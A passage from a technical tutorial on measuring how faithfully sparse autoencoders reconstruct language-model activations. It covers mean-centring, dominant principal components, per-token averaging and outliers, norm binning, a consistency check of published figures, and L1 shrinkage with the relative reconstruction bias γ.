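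But a small error in the input can be a large loss of information. A block multiplies its normalised input by weight matrices, and if the normalisation factor is roughly constant, m contributes the same amount to the result for every token, as a bias term would. Only d can then distinguish one token from another, so a reconstruction that loses half of d has lost much of that information, even if the lost half is 5% of the whole vector.

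Subtracting the dataset mean tests this token-specific part and uses the same reference point as FVE. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) centres the activations of an image classifier on the training mean so that features capture variation around the average instead of a shared offset, and reports an explained variance of 0.9978. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) subtracts each layer's mean before computing cosines between neighbouring layers, to control for norms that grow with depth. This reason is odd because cosine ignores length, but the subtraction is still sensible because it removes an offset that could make neighbouring layers look alike.

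The mean activation depends on the text used to compute it, and will probably differ between prose and computer code. Any report of a centred score should therefore state which text the mean came from. A reconstruction that always returns the mean of text other than the evaluation tokens has an FVE slightly below 0.

The decoder bias comes with the dictionary, so using it as the origin requires no dataset. Subtracting it isolates what the active features contribute. But it is the weakest choice of origin for comparing dictionaries, because each dictionary learns its own bias, and a bias further from the data gives better scores. If the bias in the worked example were −m, the constant output m would have a cosine of 0.999 and a relative error of 0.05.

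The decoder bias may not be close to the mean activation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) subtract the mean before encoding and add it back after decoding, with a decoder bias that starts at zero. With no active features, such a dictionary outputs the mean plus the bias. Subtracting only the bias would leave the vectors almost unchanged.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proves that the Pearson correlation between two vectors is their cosine similarity after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries. Calling a library's correlation function on x and x̂ therefore subtracts each vector's mean coordinate, not the dataset mean.

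### Tokens close to the mean

Centring can exaggerate small errors on tokens near x̄, because both centred measures divide by ‖x − x̄‖. With x̄ = (10, 0, 0) and a typical deviation of length 1, consider a token x = (10, 0.05, 0) reconstructed as (10, −0.05, 0), an error of length 0.1. The raw cosine is 0.99995 and the raw relative error is 0.01, but the centred cosine is −1 and the centred relative error is 2. An error of length 0.5 would give a centred relative error of 0.5 on a typical token but 10 on this one. One such token among a hundred would raise the average centred relative error by about 0.1.

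A better per-token measure for these cases divides every error by the same typical deviation:

$$\rho_\sigma=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|}{\sigma},\qquad \sigma^2=\mathrm{mean}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2$$

Dividing each token's error by σ, the root-mean-square distance of activations from their mean, keeps the relative error from becoming very large just because a token is near the mean. The mean of its square is exactly 1 − FVE when both are computed on the same tokens. However, it no longer compares the error with the token's own length, and a few very long activations can inflate σ. Centred cosine has no equivalent fix, because the direction of a tiny deviation is mostly noise. It is better to leave out tokens whose deviation is below a stated fraction of σ and to report how many were left out.

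### One direction with nearly all the variance

Subtracting a fixed vector doesn't help if activations vary enormously along one direction. Delisle and Tan studied this in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Llama-3.1 at 8B and 70B, Qwen-2.5-7B, and Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B. They trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active features on the output of each model's middle block, using five million tokens of Wikipedia articles from WikiText. They then computed the first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. They call the variance outside this direction content variance.

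The squared error splits exactly into a part along the component and a part at right angles to it. Writing FVU for the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − FVE, and w₁ for the component's share of the variance,

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

Their dictionaries reconstruct the component almost perfectly, and the error along it is less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

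$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{content}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{total}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

The approximation holds to within 0.2% on the nine models for which they report both figures, measured on 200,000 held-out tokens:

| Model | w₁ | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
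| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891.5 |

The Qwen dictionary explains 99.96% of the total variance, by far the most of the nine dictionaries, but it also leaves the most content variance unexplained, at 33.0%.

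The hidden error affects the model's loss. When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training and added it back to the output, the explained variance on Qwen rose only from 99.963% to 99.976%, but content error fell by a third and the extra loss from splicing fell by 44%. Another experiment rescaled Qwen's activations before training so that they varied more evenly across directions. Total error rose to 2.4 times the standard dictionary's, so anyone choosing by total variance would have rejected the new dictionary, even though content error fell by 39% and the spliced model's loss improved.

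The dominant component matters to the model's predictions. Replacing its value on every token with the average value raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to a random direction left the loss at about 2.59. Training a GPT-2 dictionary without the very long activations gave slightly lower content error on ordinary tokens than standard training (13.4% against 13.6%), but the loss after splicing in its reconstructions on all tokens was 5.32 instead of 4.11. A score that measures only content, or only ordinary tokens, would miss that damage.

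The size of the effect depends on the test text and the layer. Most of these figures come from passages of at most 128 tokens, which give the start of a passage more weight than long documents would. For a released Pythia-160M dictionary, going from 128-token passages to contexts of 2,049 tokens lowered the component's share from 88% to 33% and the ratio of content to total error from 8.1 to 1.5. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was 93% at layer 12 and 11% at the last layer.

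The ratio also depends on preprocessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionary has a ratio of 10.9 on raw activations but 1.03 on the normalised activations it was built for. Across the released Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, the median ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05. It is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, when the evaluation includes activations of every length. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extremely long activations from training. Excluding them from the evaluation too, which removes about 0.8% of tokens at the early and middle layers, lowers the ratio to about 1.03.

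### What this implies for cosine similarity

Delisle and Tan compute cosines between feature directions, to see whether a feature recurs in a second training run, and not between x and x̂, so the consequences for reconstruction cosine given here are inferred. Suppose the dominant component holds a share w of a token's squared deviation, and a dictionary reconstructs this component exactly but leaves a fraction f of the rest unexplained. The centred relative error is then √((1 − w)f), and the centred cosine is √(1 − (1 − w)f) if the centred reconstruction has the length that minimises the error. With Qwen's overall figures, w = 0.9989 and f = 0.33, the relative error would be 0.02 and the cosine 0.9998. Measured with the dominant component removed, they would be 0.57 and 0.82.

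Few tokens are likely to look like that, because w₁ describes the whole dataset and a handful of huge activations can produce it. Where they do, computing c and ρ for each token and then averaging removes most of the flattery, since each token counts once. Delisle and Tan's appendix on token positions shows where the variance sits. They refitted the component after dropping the first position of each passage, and then after also dropping special tokens, such as the marker that many models add at the start of a text:

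| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the effect comes from the first position, which accounts for about one token in 78 in this test. This result depends on tokenisation. Without the start marker, the share was still 91% after dropping the first position.

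Qwen's problem seems subtler than most of its tokens carrying the dominant component, which is one way to read its row. Delisle and Tan report that only 1.9% of its tokens have very large norms, but some of these probably occur after the first position, so dropping that position isn't enough. When the evaluation left out every token above a norm cutoff, the dictionary still left 1.35% of the total variance and 27.8% of the content variance unexplained. The formula for splitting FVU then implies that at least 95% of the ordinary tokens' squared distance from the mean still lies along the component.

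The mean itself can account for this. Suppose a fraction p of tokens sits a distance L away from the rest along the component. They pull the mean towards them by pL, so every ordinary token is now offset from the mean by pL in the opposite direction. The variance along the component is p(1 − p)L². Dividing the squared offset by the content variance then gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}$$

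For Qwen, p = 0.0188 and w₁ = 0.9989, so the squared offset is about 17 times the content variance, or 94% of an ordinary token's squared distance from the mean. The same calculation gives 30% for GPT-2 and 43% for Pythia-1.4B. Delisle and Tan's measurements on ordinary tokens imply shares of at least 95%, 31% and 44%, respectively. This agreement suggests that the offset explains nearly all of the effect.

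Centring on the mean of all tokens can create a shared component in tokens that had none, or enlarge one they already had. On Qwen's ordinary tokens, an unexplained variance of 1.35% corresponds to a centred cosine of about 0.993, while the content error corresponds to a cosine of about 0.85. Averaging per token does not help, because nearly every token carries the offset. The solution is to compute the mean from ordinary tokens only and to score tokens with very long activation vectors separately. Raw cosines on Qwen's ordinary tokens may also be inflated, depending on how far those tokens lie from zero, but we can't tell from these figures.

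### The mean predictor as a baseline

The mean predictor, which always returns x̄, is a much better baseline for any of these scores than random vectors. A random vector's cosine with an activation is so close to zero that every dictionary easily beats it, including one that always returns the same vector. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses the mean as a baseline for a model that reads particle-detector data. It scores reconstructions against the mean activation by R², which has the same form as FVE. It also splices the reconstructions into the model and compares the resulting change in the output with the change from substituting the mean.

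For relative error, comparing the dictionary with the mean predictor gives the same information as centring. The mean predictor's raw relative error is ‖x − x̄‖/‖x‖, and dividing the dictionary's raw relative error by it gives exactly the centred relative error. For cosine, it is useful to divide the dictionary's direction error, 1 − c², by the mean predictor's. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.25 for the reconstruction (10, 0.75, 0.433), which matches its unexplained variance, although its raw cosine differs from the mean predictor's only in the third decimal place.

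Continuing the earlier code, with `x_fit` holding ordinary tokens from separate text:

```python
mu = x_fit.float().mean(0)
d, dh = x - mu, xh - mu
nd = d.norm(dim=-1)

c_mu   = (d * dh).sum(-1) / (nd * dh.norm(dim=-1))
rho_mu = (x - xh).norm(dim=-1) / nd

c_base   = (x @ mu) / (nx * mu.norm())
rho_base = nd / nx
```

The last two lines are the mean predictor's raw scores on the same tokens. Using the mean of all tokens here would bring back the Qwen problem, because outliers would pull that mean away from the ordinary tokens and make it easy to beat.

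The mean is an easy baseline to beat. Delisle and Tan also tried a stricter one, which keeps the 64 largest principal-component coefficients for each token, excluding the dominant one. It leaves 36% of the content variance unexplained on GPT-2 and 47% on Qwen, while their dictionaries with 64 active features leave 14% and 32%.

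## Averaging over tokens without hiding the bad ones

An evaluation produces one c, one r and one ρ for every token, and it may cover millions of tokens. The usual summary, MSE, gives long activations far more influence than short ones. The error on a token has length ρ‖x‖, so

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|x_i\|^2\,\rho_i^2$$

At the same relative error, an activation ten times as long as another adds a hundred times as much to the total. Dividing by the total squared length gives a weighted average of ρ², with weights that sum to 1:

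$$\frac{\sum_i\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}=\sum_i w_i\,\rho_i^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{\sum_j\|x_j\|^2}$$

FVE has the same structure, but it weights each token by its squared distance from the mean activation. A plain mean of ρ or c weights every token equally, at 1/N.

These weights can be very unequal. Naihin and Stambler compared a standard dictionary for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with one that scores features mostly by cosine. The features that only the standard dictionary had learned fired on activations with a mean norm of 9,689, 48 times the average in their sample. In an MSE, an activation with that norm has about 2,300 times the weight of one with an average norm.

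### One long token can reverse a ranking

For example, a sample of 100 tokens might have 99 activations of length 10 and one of length 1,000. Suppose dictionary A has a relative error of 0.6 on each ordinary token and 0.01 on the long one, while dictionary B's errors are 0.4 and 0.1.

A's error vectors have length 6 on the ordinary tokens and 10 on the long one, so its total squared error is 99 × 36 + 100 = 3,664. B's error vectors have lengths 4 and 100, which gives 99 × 16 + 10,000 = 11,584. A's MSE is about a third of B's, but B is closer to the original on 99 of the 100 tokens and has a lower mean relative error, 0.397 compared with 0.594.

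The table gives other summaries of the same two dictionaries. Its cosines are c = √(1 − ρ²), which assumes that each reconstruction has the best length for its direction.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 3,664 | 11,584 | A |
| Squared error ÷ squared length, both summed first | 0.0036 | 0.0115 | A |
| Pooled cosine | 0.998 | 0.994 | A |
| Error length ÷ activation length, both summed first | 0.304 | 0.249 | B |
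| Mean ρ | 0.594 | 0.397 | B |
| Median ρ | 0.600 | 0.400 | B |
| Mean c | 0.802 | 0.917 | B |

The pooled cosine is the cosine similarity computed after flattening all the activations into one vector and all the reconstructions into another. It equals the sum of x·x̂ over tokens divided by √(Σ‖x‖² Σ‖x̂‖²), so activations with large norms dominate it, as they dominate MSE. Dictionary A has a pooled cosine of 0.998, although its cosine on 99% of tokens is 0.80. It is easy to flatten the activations by accident and hard to notice the mistake, because 0.998 is a plausible cosine for a good dictionary.

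The long token accounts for 99% of the total squared length. A's advantage on it is 0.0099 times its squared length, while B's advantage on the other 99 tokens totals 1,980. MSE would therefore favour B if the long activation were shorter than about 447. The ranking also depends on the sample. If 1% of the tokens in a large corpus are long, a random sample of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no long ones, in which case B wins on MSE too.

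Either ranking can be right, depending on the use. A is better if the model's behaviour depends on reconstructing the long activation almost exactly, and B is better for studying what the dictionary finds in ordinary text. A user who ranks dictionaries by MSE makes this choice implicitly.

### What each summary leaves out

The ratio of averages sums over tokens before dividing, while the average of ratios divides for each token and then averages. In the example, A accounts for 99.6% of the squared length by the ratio of averages but 64% by the average of ratios. For B, the figures are 98.9% and 84%. Both calculations are called FVE when distances are measured from the mean activation instead of from zero, and the example shows how much they can differ for the same dictionary and text. When a few activations are very long, the ratio of averages barely reflects how well ordinary tokens are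 reconstructed. The average of ratios barely reflects those few activations, and tokens close to the mean produce enormous values in it.

Some code computes an FVE for each batch and averages the results, which can differ from the FVE of all the batches together. Suppose one batch has a squared error of 10 and a variance of 100, and another has an error of 10 and a variance of 1,000. Their FVEs are 0.90 and 0.99, which average to 0.945, but the FVE of the two batches together is 1 − 20/1,100, or 0.982. The gap grows when activations with large norms are concentrated in some batches. Summing the numerators and denominators over the whole evaluation before dividing removes the dependence on batch size.

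Even before evaluation, training choices can change how tokens are weighted. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the training code scales every activation from Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B to length 1. The squared error on each scaled activation is then ρ², so an ordinary MSE becomes the mean squared relative error, which weights all tokens equally. Scaling discards the original lengths, so anyone who splices the dictionary's output into the model has to restore them separately.

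Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because ρ has no upper limit. A single token with ρ = 100 among a thousand raises the mean by 0.1. Two dictionaries can also share a mean and behave quite differently. Suppose C has ρ = 0.2 on 95% of tokens and 3.0 on the rest, while D has 0.34 on every token. Both have a mean of 0.34:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ρ | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Median ρ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
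| 99th percentile of ρ | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| Share of tokens with ρ above 1 | 5% | 0% |

C is better on most tokens but returns something worse than the zero vector on one token in twenty. The median alone would make C look better and hide these failures, because it doesn't measure how large the errors are on the worse half of the tokens. An upper percentile shows the failures but is noisier. The 99th percentile of 1,000 tokens depends on the worst ten, which may all come from the same unusual passage. The share of tokens with ρ above 1 is easy to explain and has a fixed meaning, so it is a good number to report with the median.

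The lower percentiles of c likewise show how badly direction is reconstructed on the worst tokens. Because c lies between −1 and 1, a few very bad reconstructions move its mean much less than they move the mean of ρ. This makes the mean cosine stable but poor at detecting such failures. If 1% of the tokens drop from a cosine of 0.9 to 0, the mean falls by only 0.009.

Equal weighting also favours whatever is common in the evaluation text. Commas and function words get a lot of weight in total, and a rare token type gets almost none. If the evaluation uses passages of 128 tokens and the dictionary fails completely on the first token of each, with ρ = 1 there, that failure adds less than 0.008 to the mean, even though every later token in the passage may depend on that first activation. The same problem arises for a kind of text that makes up 1% of the corpus but is the reason someone trained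 the dictionary. Scoring such tokens as a separate group fixes this, whereas no choice of average does, because which tokens matter depends on the user.

Passage length also affects the mean loss. Lieberum and colleagues found almost no reconstruction loss on the first few tokens of a sequence, and these tokens make up a larger share of short passages than of long ones.

### Which tokens to leave out

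Models process passages in batches, and code fills the short ones with padding tokens to make them all the same length. Errors on padding are irrelevant because it carries no text and doesn't affect the real tokens, but including them can change a score considerably. If 40% of positions are padding with ρ = 0.05, because their activations are nearly identical and easy to reconstruct, and the real tokens have ρ = 0.4, the mean over all positions is 0.26. Padding also pulls the mean activation x̄ towards itself, which affects every centred score. The attention mask, which marks the positions the model should ignore, identifies padding reliably. Checking the token's identity is riskier, because some code pads with the end-of-text marker, which can also occur legitimately in the text.

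Leaving out the first real position is more debatable. The argument for it is that this activation is often an extreme outlier that has little to do with the text. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (BOS is the beginning-of-sequence marker) examines a model in which the massive activation appears only at the first position, so removing one token per passage removes every such outlier.

Hansen noticed that repeated tokens at the start of the context trigger outlier activations at layer 2 of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. A mask for position 0 would miss some of these. A cutoff on the norm would catch them, but the evaluator has to choose the cutoff, and a tighter one can improve the score just by removing difficult tokens. Evaluators should report the share of tokens removed alongside any score that uses a cutoff.

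There is also evidence that the outliers have a function and are not just noise. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a talk from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that a small fraction of outliers works together with the normalisation layers to rescale all the other components. If that's right, a dictionary that gets an outlier's length wrong may disturb the rest of the computation, and a masked score will not reflect this. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment, training without very long activations slightly improved results on ordinary tokens but badly damaged the spliced model, which also suggests that outliers matter.

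A sensible compromise is to exclude outlier tokens from the main average and report their error separately. This keeps them from distorting the average while still showing when the dictionary reconstructs them badly.

The fidelity score and the splicing experiment also have to cover the same token positions. If the score leaves out the first position but the spliced run replaces every activation, a large rise in the model's loss could come entirely from a token the score doesn't cover. Either the splice should leave the positions the score omits untouched, or the score should include them.

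Storing c, r and ρ for two million tokens as 32-bit numbers takes only 24 megabytes, so there is little reason to keep only running averages. Continuing the earlier code, with `mask` and `pos` holding one entry per row of `x`:

```python
keep = mask.bool() & (pos > 0)   # pos counts from the first real token
rk, nk = rho[keep], nx[keep]

pooled = ((rk * nk)**2).sum() / (nk**2).sum()
levels = torch.tensor([0.5, 0.9, 0.99], device=rk.device)
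print(pooled, rk.mean(), torch.quantile(rk, levels), (rk > 1).float().mean())

cuts  = torch.tensor([0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.99], device=nk.device)
edges = torch.quantile(nk, cuts)
bins  = torch.bucketize(nk, edges)
for b in range(5):
    s = bins == b
    print(b, nk[s].mean(), rk[s].median(), (rk[s] > 1).float().mean())
```

The comment on `pos` matters when the code pads on the left, because the first real token is then not in the first column. The loop prints results for five groups of tokens sorted by activation norm, with a separate group for the 1% with the largest norms. Four equal groups would mix the extreme activations with moderately large ones. If 2% of tokens are outliers, they make up only 8% of the top quartile.

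### Grouping tokens by norm

Sorting tokens into bins by activation norm shows whether a dictionary fails on long activations, which an overall average can't show. Naihin and Stambler did this on Qwen3-8B with four equal-sized bins, measuring the norm after subtracting the decoder bias. The table gives the FVE in each bin for three of their dictionaries. The cosine-scored dictionary reduces the influence of length on which features fire. The length-restoring dictionary does this too, and also rescales each output to the input's length, measured from the decoder bias.

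| Tokens | Standard | Cosine-scored | Length-restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.738 |
| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | −0.200 |
| All tokens | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The dictionaries have almost identical FVEs overall and in the first three bins, but their FVEs on the longest quarter are far apart. A dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues had trained independently scored −136 on its longest quarter, so the result isn't peculiar to one training run. The length-restoring dictionary's outputs have the right length by construction, so its FVE of −0.2 must come from errors in direction.

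Average L0 hides a similar difference. Each of these dictionaries has a budget that averages 80 features per token over a batch, so some tokens can use many more than others. On the tokens where features unique to a cosine-scored dictionary fired, the standard dictionary used 328 features per token and the cosine-scored one used 122. A table of errors by norm is easier to interpret if it also shows the number of active features in each bin.

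Binning can also change a conclusion drawn from pooled data. Naihin and Stambler tested whether the cosine between a feature's direction and an activation predicts the effect of removing that direction better than the dot product does. Over all tokens, cosine was the better predictor for 80–87% of features. Within single norm quartiles, it was better for only 40–70%, so much of its pooled advantage came from differences in norm between the quartiles.

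### Checking the figure of −184

The standard dictionary's reconstructions in the longest quarter had 9.5 times the norm of their inputs, so their squared relative error was at least 72. Errors that large are hard to reconcile with an FVE of 0.77 over all tokens.

In a footnote, Naihin and Stambler attribute the large negative FVE to the small variance within that quarter, and conclude that the quarter's errors add only modestly to the total.

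We can test this explanation with the reported numbers. If V is the variance over all tokens, an overall FVE of 0.770 means that the mean squared error is 0.23V. Each bin holds a quarter of the tokens, so the mean squared error in the longest quarter is at most 4 × 0.23V = 0.92V, the value it would have if the other three bins had no error. An FVE of −183.5 in that quarter means that its mean squared error is 184.5 times the variance within the bin. That variance is therefore at most 0.92V/184.5, or 0.5% of V.

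That condition is very demanding. V can't exceed the mean squared distance of all activations from the decoder bias, and the longest quarter of activations contains the largest of those distances, so a typical activation in that quarter would be no farther from the quarter's mean than about 7% of the quarter's root-mean-square length. Naihin and Stambler list an evaluation set of two million held-out tokens of web text, so half a million tokens would need to have nearly the same activation.

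The norm ratio of 9.5 requires the opposite condition, that tokens in the longest quarter vary widely in length. Overshoots on moderately long tokens could then inflate the average ratio, while a few extremely long tokens, which the dictionary reconstructs well, supply most of V. For example, suppose that 2% of all tokens have length 10,000 and share a direction, that the others have length 100, and that the dictionary's reconstructions of the other tokens in the longest quarter are ten times too long. The average ratio in that quarter is about 9.3, and the overshoot lowers overall FVE by only about 0.1. But the variance within the quarter is then several times V, and the footnote requires it to be at most 0.5% of V. If the activations in that quarter were instead nearly identical, they would all have nearly the same length, and a ratio of 9.5 would imply an error almost 80 times larger than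 the overall FVE allows. No realistic set of activations satisfies both conditions.

A difference in definitions doesn't explain the mismatch either. The paper describes FVE as "computed per token and aggregated", which could mean an average of per-token ratios. If every token is weighted equally, a quarter of them having squared relative errors above 72 would make the overall FVE about −17, which widens the mismatch. Differences between training runs are also too small to explain it, because the overall FVE varied by only 0.0002 across three seeds and the quartile figures come from one of them.

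The remaining possibility is that the overall and quartile figures come from different tokens. The paper mentions no mask, but it tags the two sets of figures with different experiment numbers, so each set may come from a separate script with its own token selection. Other numbers in the paper also disagree. In the main text, the cosine-scored reconstructions in the longest quarter have 0.55 times the input norm, while in the appendix they have about 1.0 times. One appendix reports an FVE of at least 0.97 and another reports 0.72 for what appear to be the same dictionaries, since their scores on a separate benchmark are identical. A gap that large suggests that the paper computes FVE with more than one formula or token set.

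The three published figures (an overall FVE of 0.77, a top-quartile FVE of −184 and a 9.5-fold norm ratio) are inconsistent with each other. The comparison between encoders is more credible than the individual values, because the same analysis gave −183.5 for one encoder and 0.329 for the other, and a fault in the analysis would have to affect the two very differently to produce that gap. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the standard dictionary does much worse on long activations, but the 9.5 figure is not reliable enough to quote as the typical overshoot for a quarter of all tokens. Naihin and Stambler released their code and the main checkpoints, so anyone can resolve the inconsistency by computing r and ρ for each token, applying one mask throughout, and deriving the overall and quartile figures from the same list.

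## Detecting reconstructions that are too short or too long

An L1 penalty on feature strengths shortens reconstructions, but a norm ratio r below 1 doesn't prove that it has done so. When a reconstruction's direction is imperfect, its best length gives r = c, where c is the cosine similarity and is itself below 1. The relative reconstruction bias, γ, compares reconstructions with their best length across a whole dataset, in a single number.

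### How an L1 penalty shortens reconstructions

An autoencoder with an L1 penalty minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,\|f\|_1$$

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths. Developers used this sum in place of the number of active features because the count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They also had to fix the length of each dictionary direction. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty for free by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

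Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, drew attention to the side effect with a one-dimensional example. A single feature has a true value of 1, and the autoencoder returns a. The loss is (1 − a)² + λa, and its slope is −2(1 − a) + λ, which is zero at

$$a = 1-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With λ = 1, the best value of a is 1/2. The autoencoder could return exactly 1, but halving the output lowers the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 in squared error. Some reduction always lowers the total loss, however small λ is, because the penalty falls in proportion to the reduction, while the error grows only with its square.

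If the true value is g instead of 1, the best output is g − λ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every feature, and a feature whose true value is below λ/2 never fires. At λ = 1, a value of 10 becomes 9.5, a value of 1 becomes 0.5 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.

Shrinkage also changes the reconstruction's direction, because weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones. For example, with λ = 1, two features at right angles with true strengths 3 and 1 are reconstructed with strengths 2.5 and 0.5. The reconstruction is 19% too short, and its cosine with the activation is 0.992. Rescaling it by the best single factor cuts the squared error from 0.50 to 0.15, and the remaining error comes from the change in direction.

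How much a given λ shrinks features depends on how the loss is scaled. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* multiplies the squared error by ½, so λ = 1 would reduce a true value of 1 to 0. Wright and Sharkey's training loss divides the squared error by the width n, so each feature shrinks by λn/2, or about 0.51 with their settings of λ = 0.002 and n = 512.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain the problem by noting that the encoder both detects which features are active and estimates how strong they are. Detection requires the penalty, because without it too many features would fire. For a feature that is going to fire anyway, the penalty only biases the estimate.

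### The relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues define γ through the single number s that would most improve a dictionary if it multiplied every reconstruction. They set γ = 1/s. Write A for the mean of ‖x̂‖², B for the mean of x̂·x, and C for the mean of ‖x‖². Then

$$\mathrm{mean}\,\|s\hat{x}-x\|^2=s^2A-2sB+C$$

The derivative with respect to s is 2sA − 2B, which is zero at s = B/A. Therefore

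$$\gamma=\frac{A}{B}=\frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,(\hat{x}\cdot x)}$$

A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too short for their directions, and a value above 1 means they are too long. The mean squared error D equals A − 2B + C, so B = (A + C − D)/2 and

$$\gamma=\frac{2A}{A+C-D}$$

This version needs only three averages, which are easy to log during training. Suppose C is 1, A is 0.70 and D is 0.20. The reconstructions have about 84% of the root-mean-square length of the activations, but γ is 1.4/1.5 ≈ 0.93. The reconstructions are therefore about 7% shorter than their best length, and the rest of the shortfall comes from imperfect directions.

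For a single token, the dot product x̂·x equals c‖x‖‖x̂‖, so

$$\gamma=\frac{\|\hat{x}\|^2}{c\,\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}=\frac{r}{c}$$

At the best length, r = c and γ = 1. Of the three reconstructions of (10, 0) used earlier, (8, 0) has γ = 0.80 and (10, 2) has γ = 1.04. The third, (9.6, 1.96), has γ = 1 although it is 2% shorter than the activation.

It is easy to mistakenly compute B/C, the multiple of x that best matches x̂, instead of γ = A/B. For a single token, B/C equals rc, which is c² at the best length, so it falls below 1 for any imperfect dictionary, biased or not. Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected an error in their derivation of γ after the first version of their paper, so anyone reusing old code should check that it computes A/B.

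A short argument shows that an L1 penalty forces γ below 1 in any fully trained dictionary. Multiplying all the encoder's weights and biases by s multiplies every feature strength by s without changing which features fire. At the end of training, a small change in s can't lower the loss, which means that

$$\mathrm{mean}\,\big[(\hat{x}-b_{dec})\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big]=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\,\|f\|_1$$

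The decoder bias b_dec carries no penalty, so training moves it until the average error vector is zero. The b_dec term on the left then vanishes, and what remains is B − A. Hence

$$\gamma=\frac{A}{A+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\,\|f\|_1}$$

The formula matches the one-feature case, which has no bias. There, A and the second term in the denominator are both 0.25, and γ is 0.5. In practice, training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so a measured γ will differ slightly from this value.

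### What repairing the length achieves

Wright and Sharkey measured r in dictionaries of 2,048 features that they had trained with an L1 penalty on each layer of Pythia-70M. They then froze the encoder and continued training without the penalty, adjusting only the decoder and one scaling factor per feature. The table gives the average norm ratio before and after this second stage, the earlier ratio divided by the later one, and the fall in mean squared error.

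| Layer | r before | r after | Before ÷ after | Fall in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 0.91 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 0.92 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 0.91 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 0.99 | 12% |

Without the penalty, training should bring the reconstructions close to their best length, so dividing the old ratio by the new one gives an estimate of γ. The estimate is rough because the extra training also changed the dictionary's directions slightly. At layer 3 the original reconstructions were about 16% shorter than the activations but only about 9% shorter than the repaired reconstructions, so shrinkage seems to account for a little over half of the shortfall. Wright and Sharkey suggest that the gap left in layers 1 to 5 comes from features the encoder misses. That explanation fits the r = c result,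 because missing features lower the cosine, which makes the best length shorter.

They also spliced the repaired reconstructions into the model and measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. The repair removed 24% of the increase in perplexity that the original dictionaries caused. Training only the scaling factors removed 16% of the increase and lowered the mean squared error by 6%. Training the encoder as well made many more features fire, which defeats the purpose of a sparse dictionary.

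If the penalty subtracts the same constant from every feature, the correction a feature needs should depend on its strength, not on how often it fires. At layer 5, weaker features did need larger scaling factors, but so did features that fired more often. Scaling factors correlated at least as strongly with frequency (0.79) as with strength (−0.71), so the penalty is probably not the only influence on feature strengths in a real dictionary.

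The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoids shrinkage during training by splitting the encoder into two paths. One path determines which features fire, and the L1 penalty applies only to that path. The other sets their strengths and is trained only to reduce reconstruction error. In 2024 they compared it with standard L1 autoencoders on the one-layer model GELU-1L and on Pythia-2.8B. On both models, γ was close to 1 for the gated dictionaries and below 1 for the standard ones. On GELU-1L, the standard dictionaries' γ fell further as λ increased.

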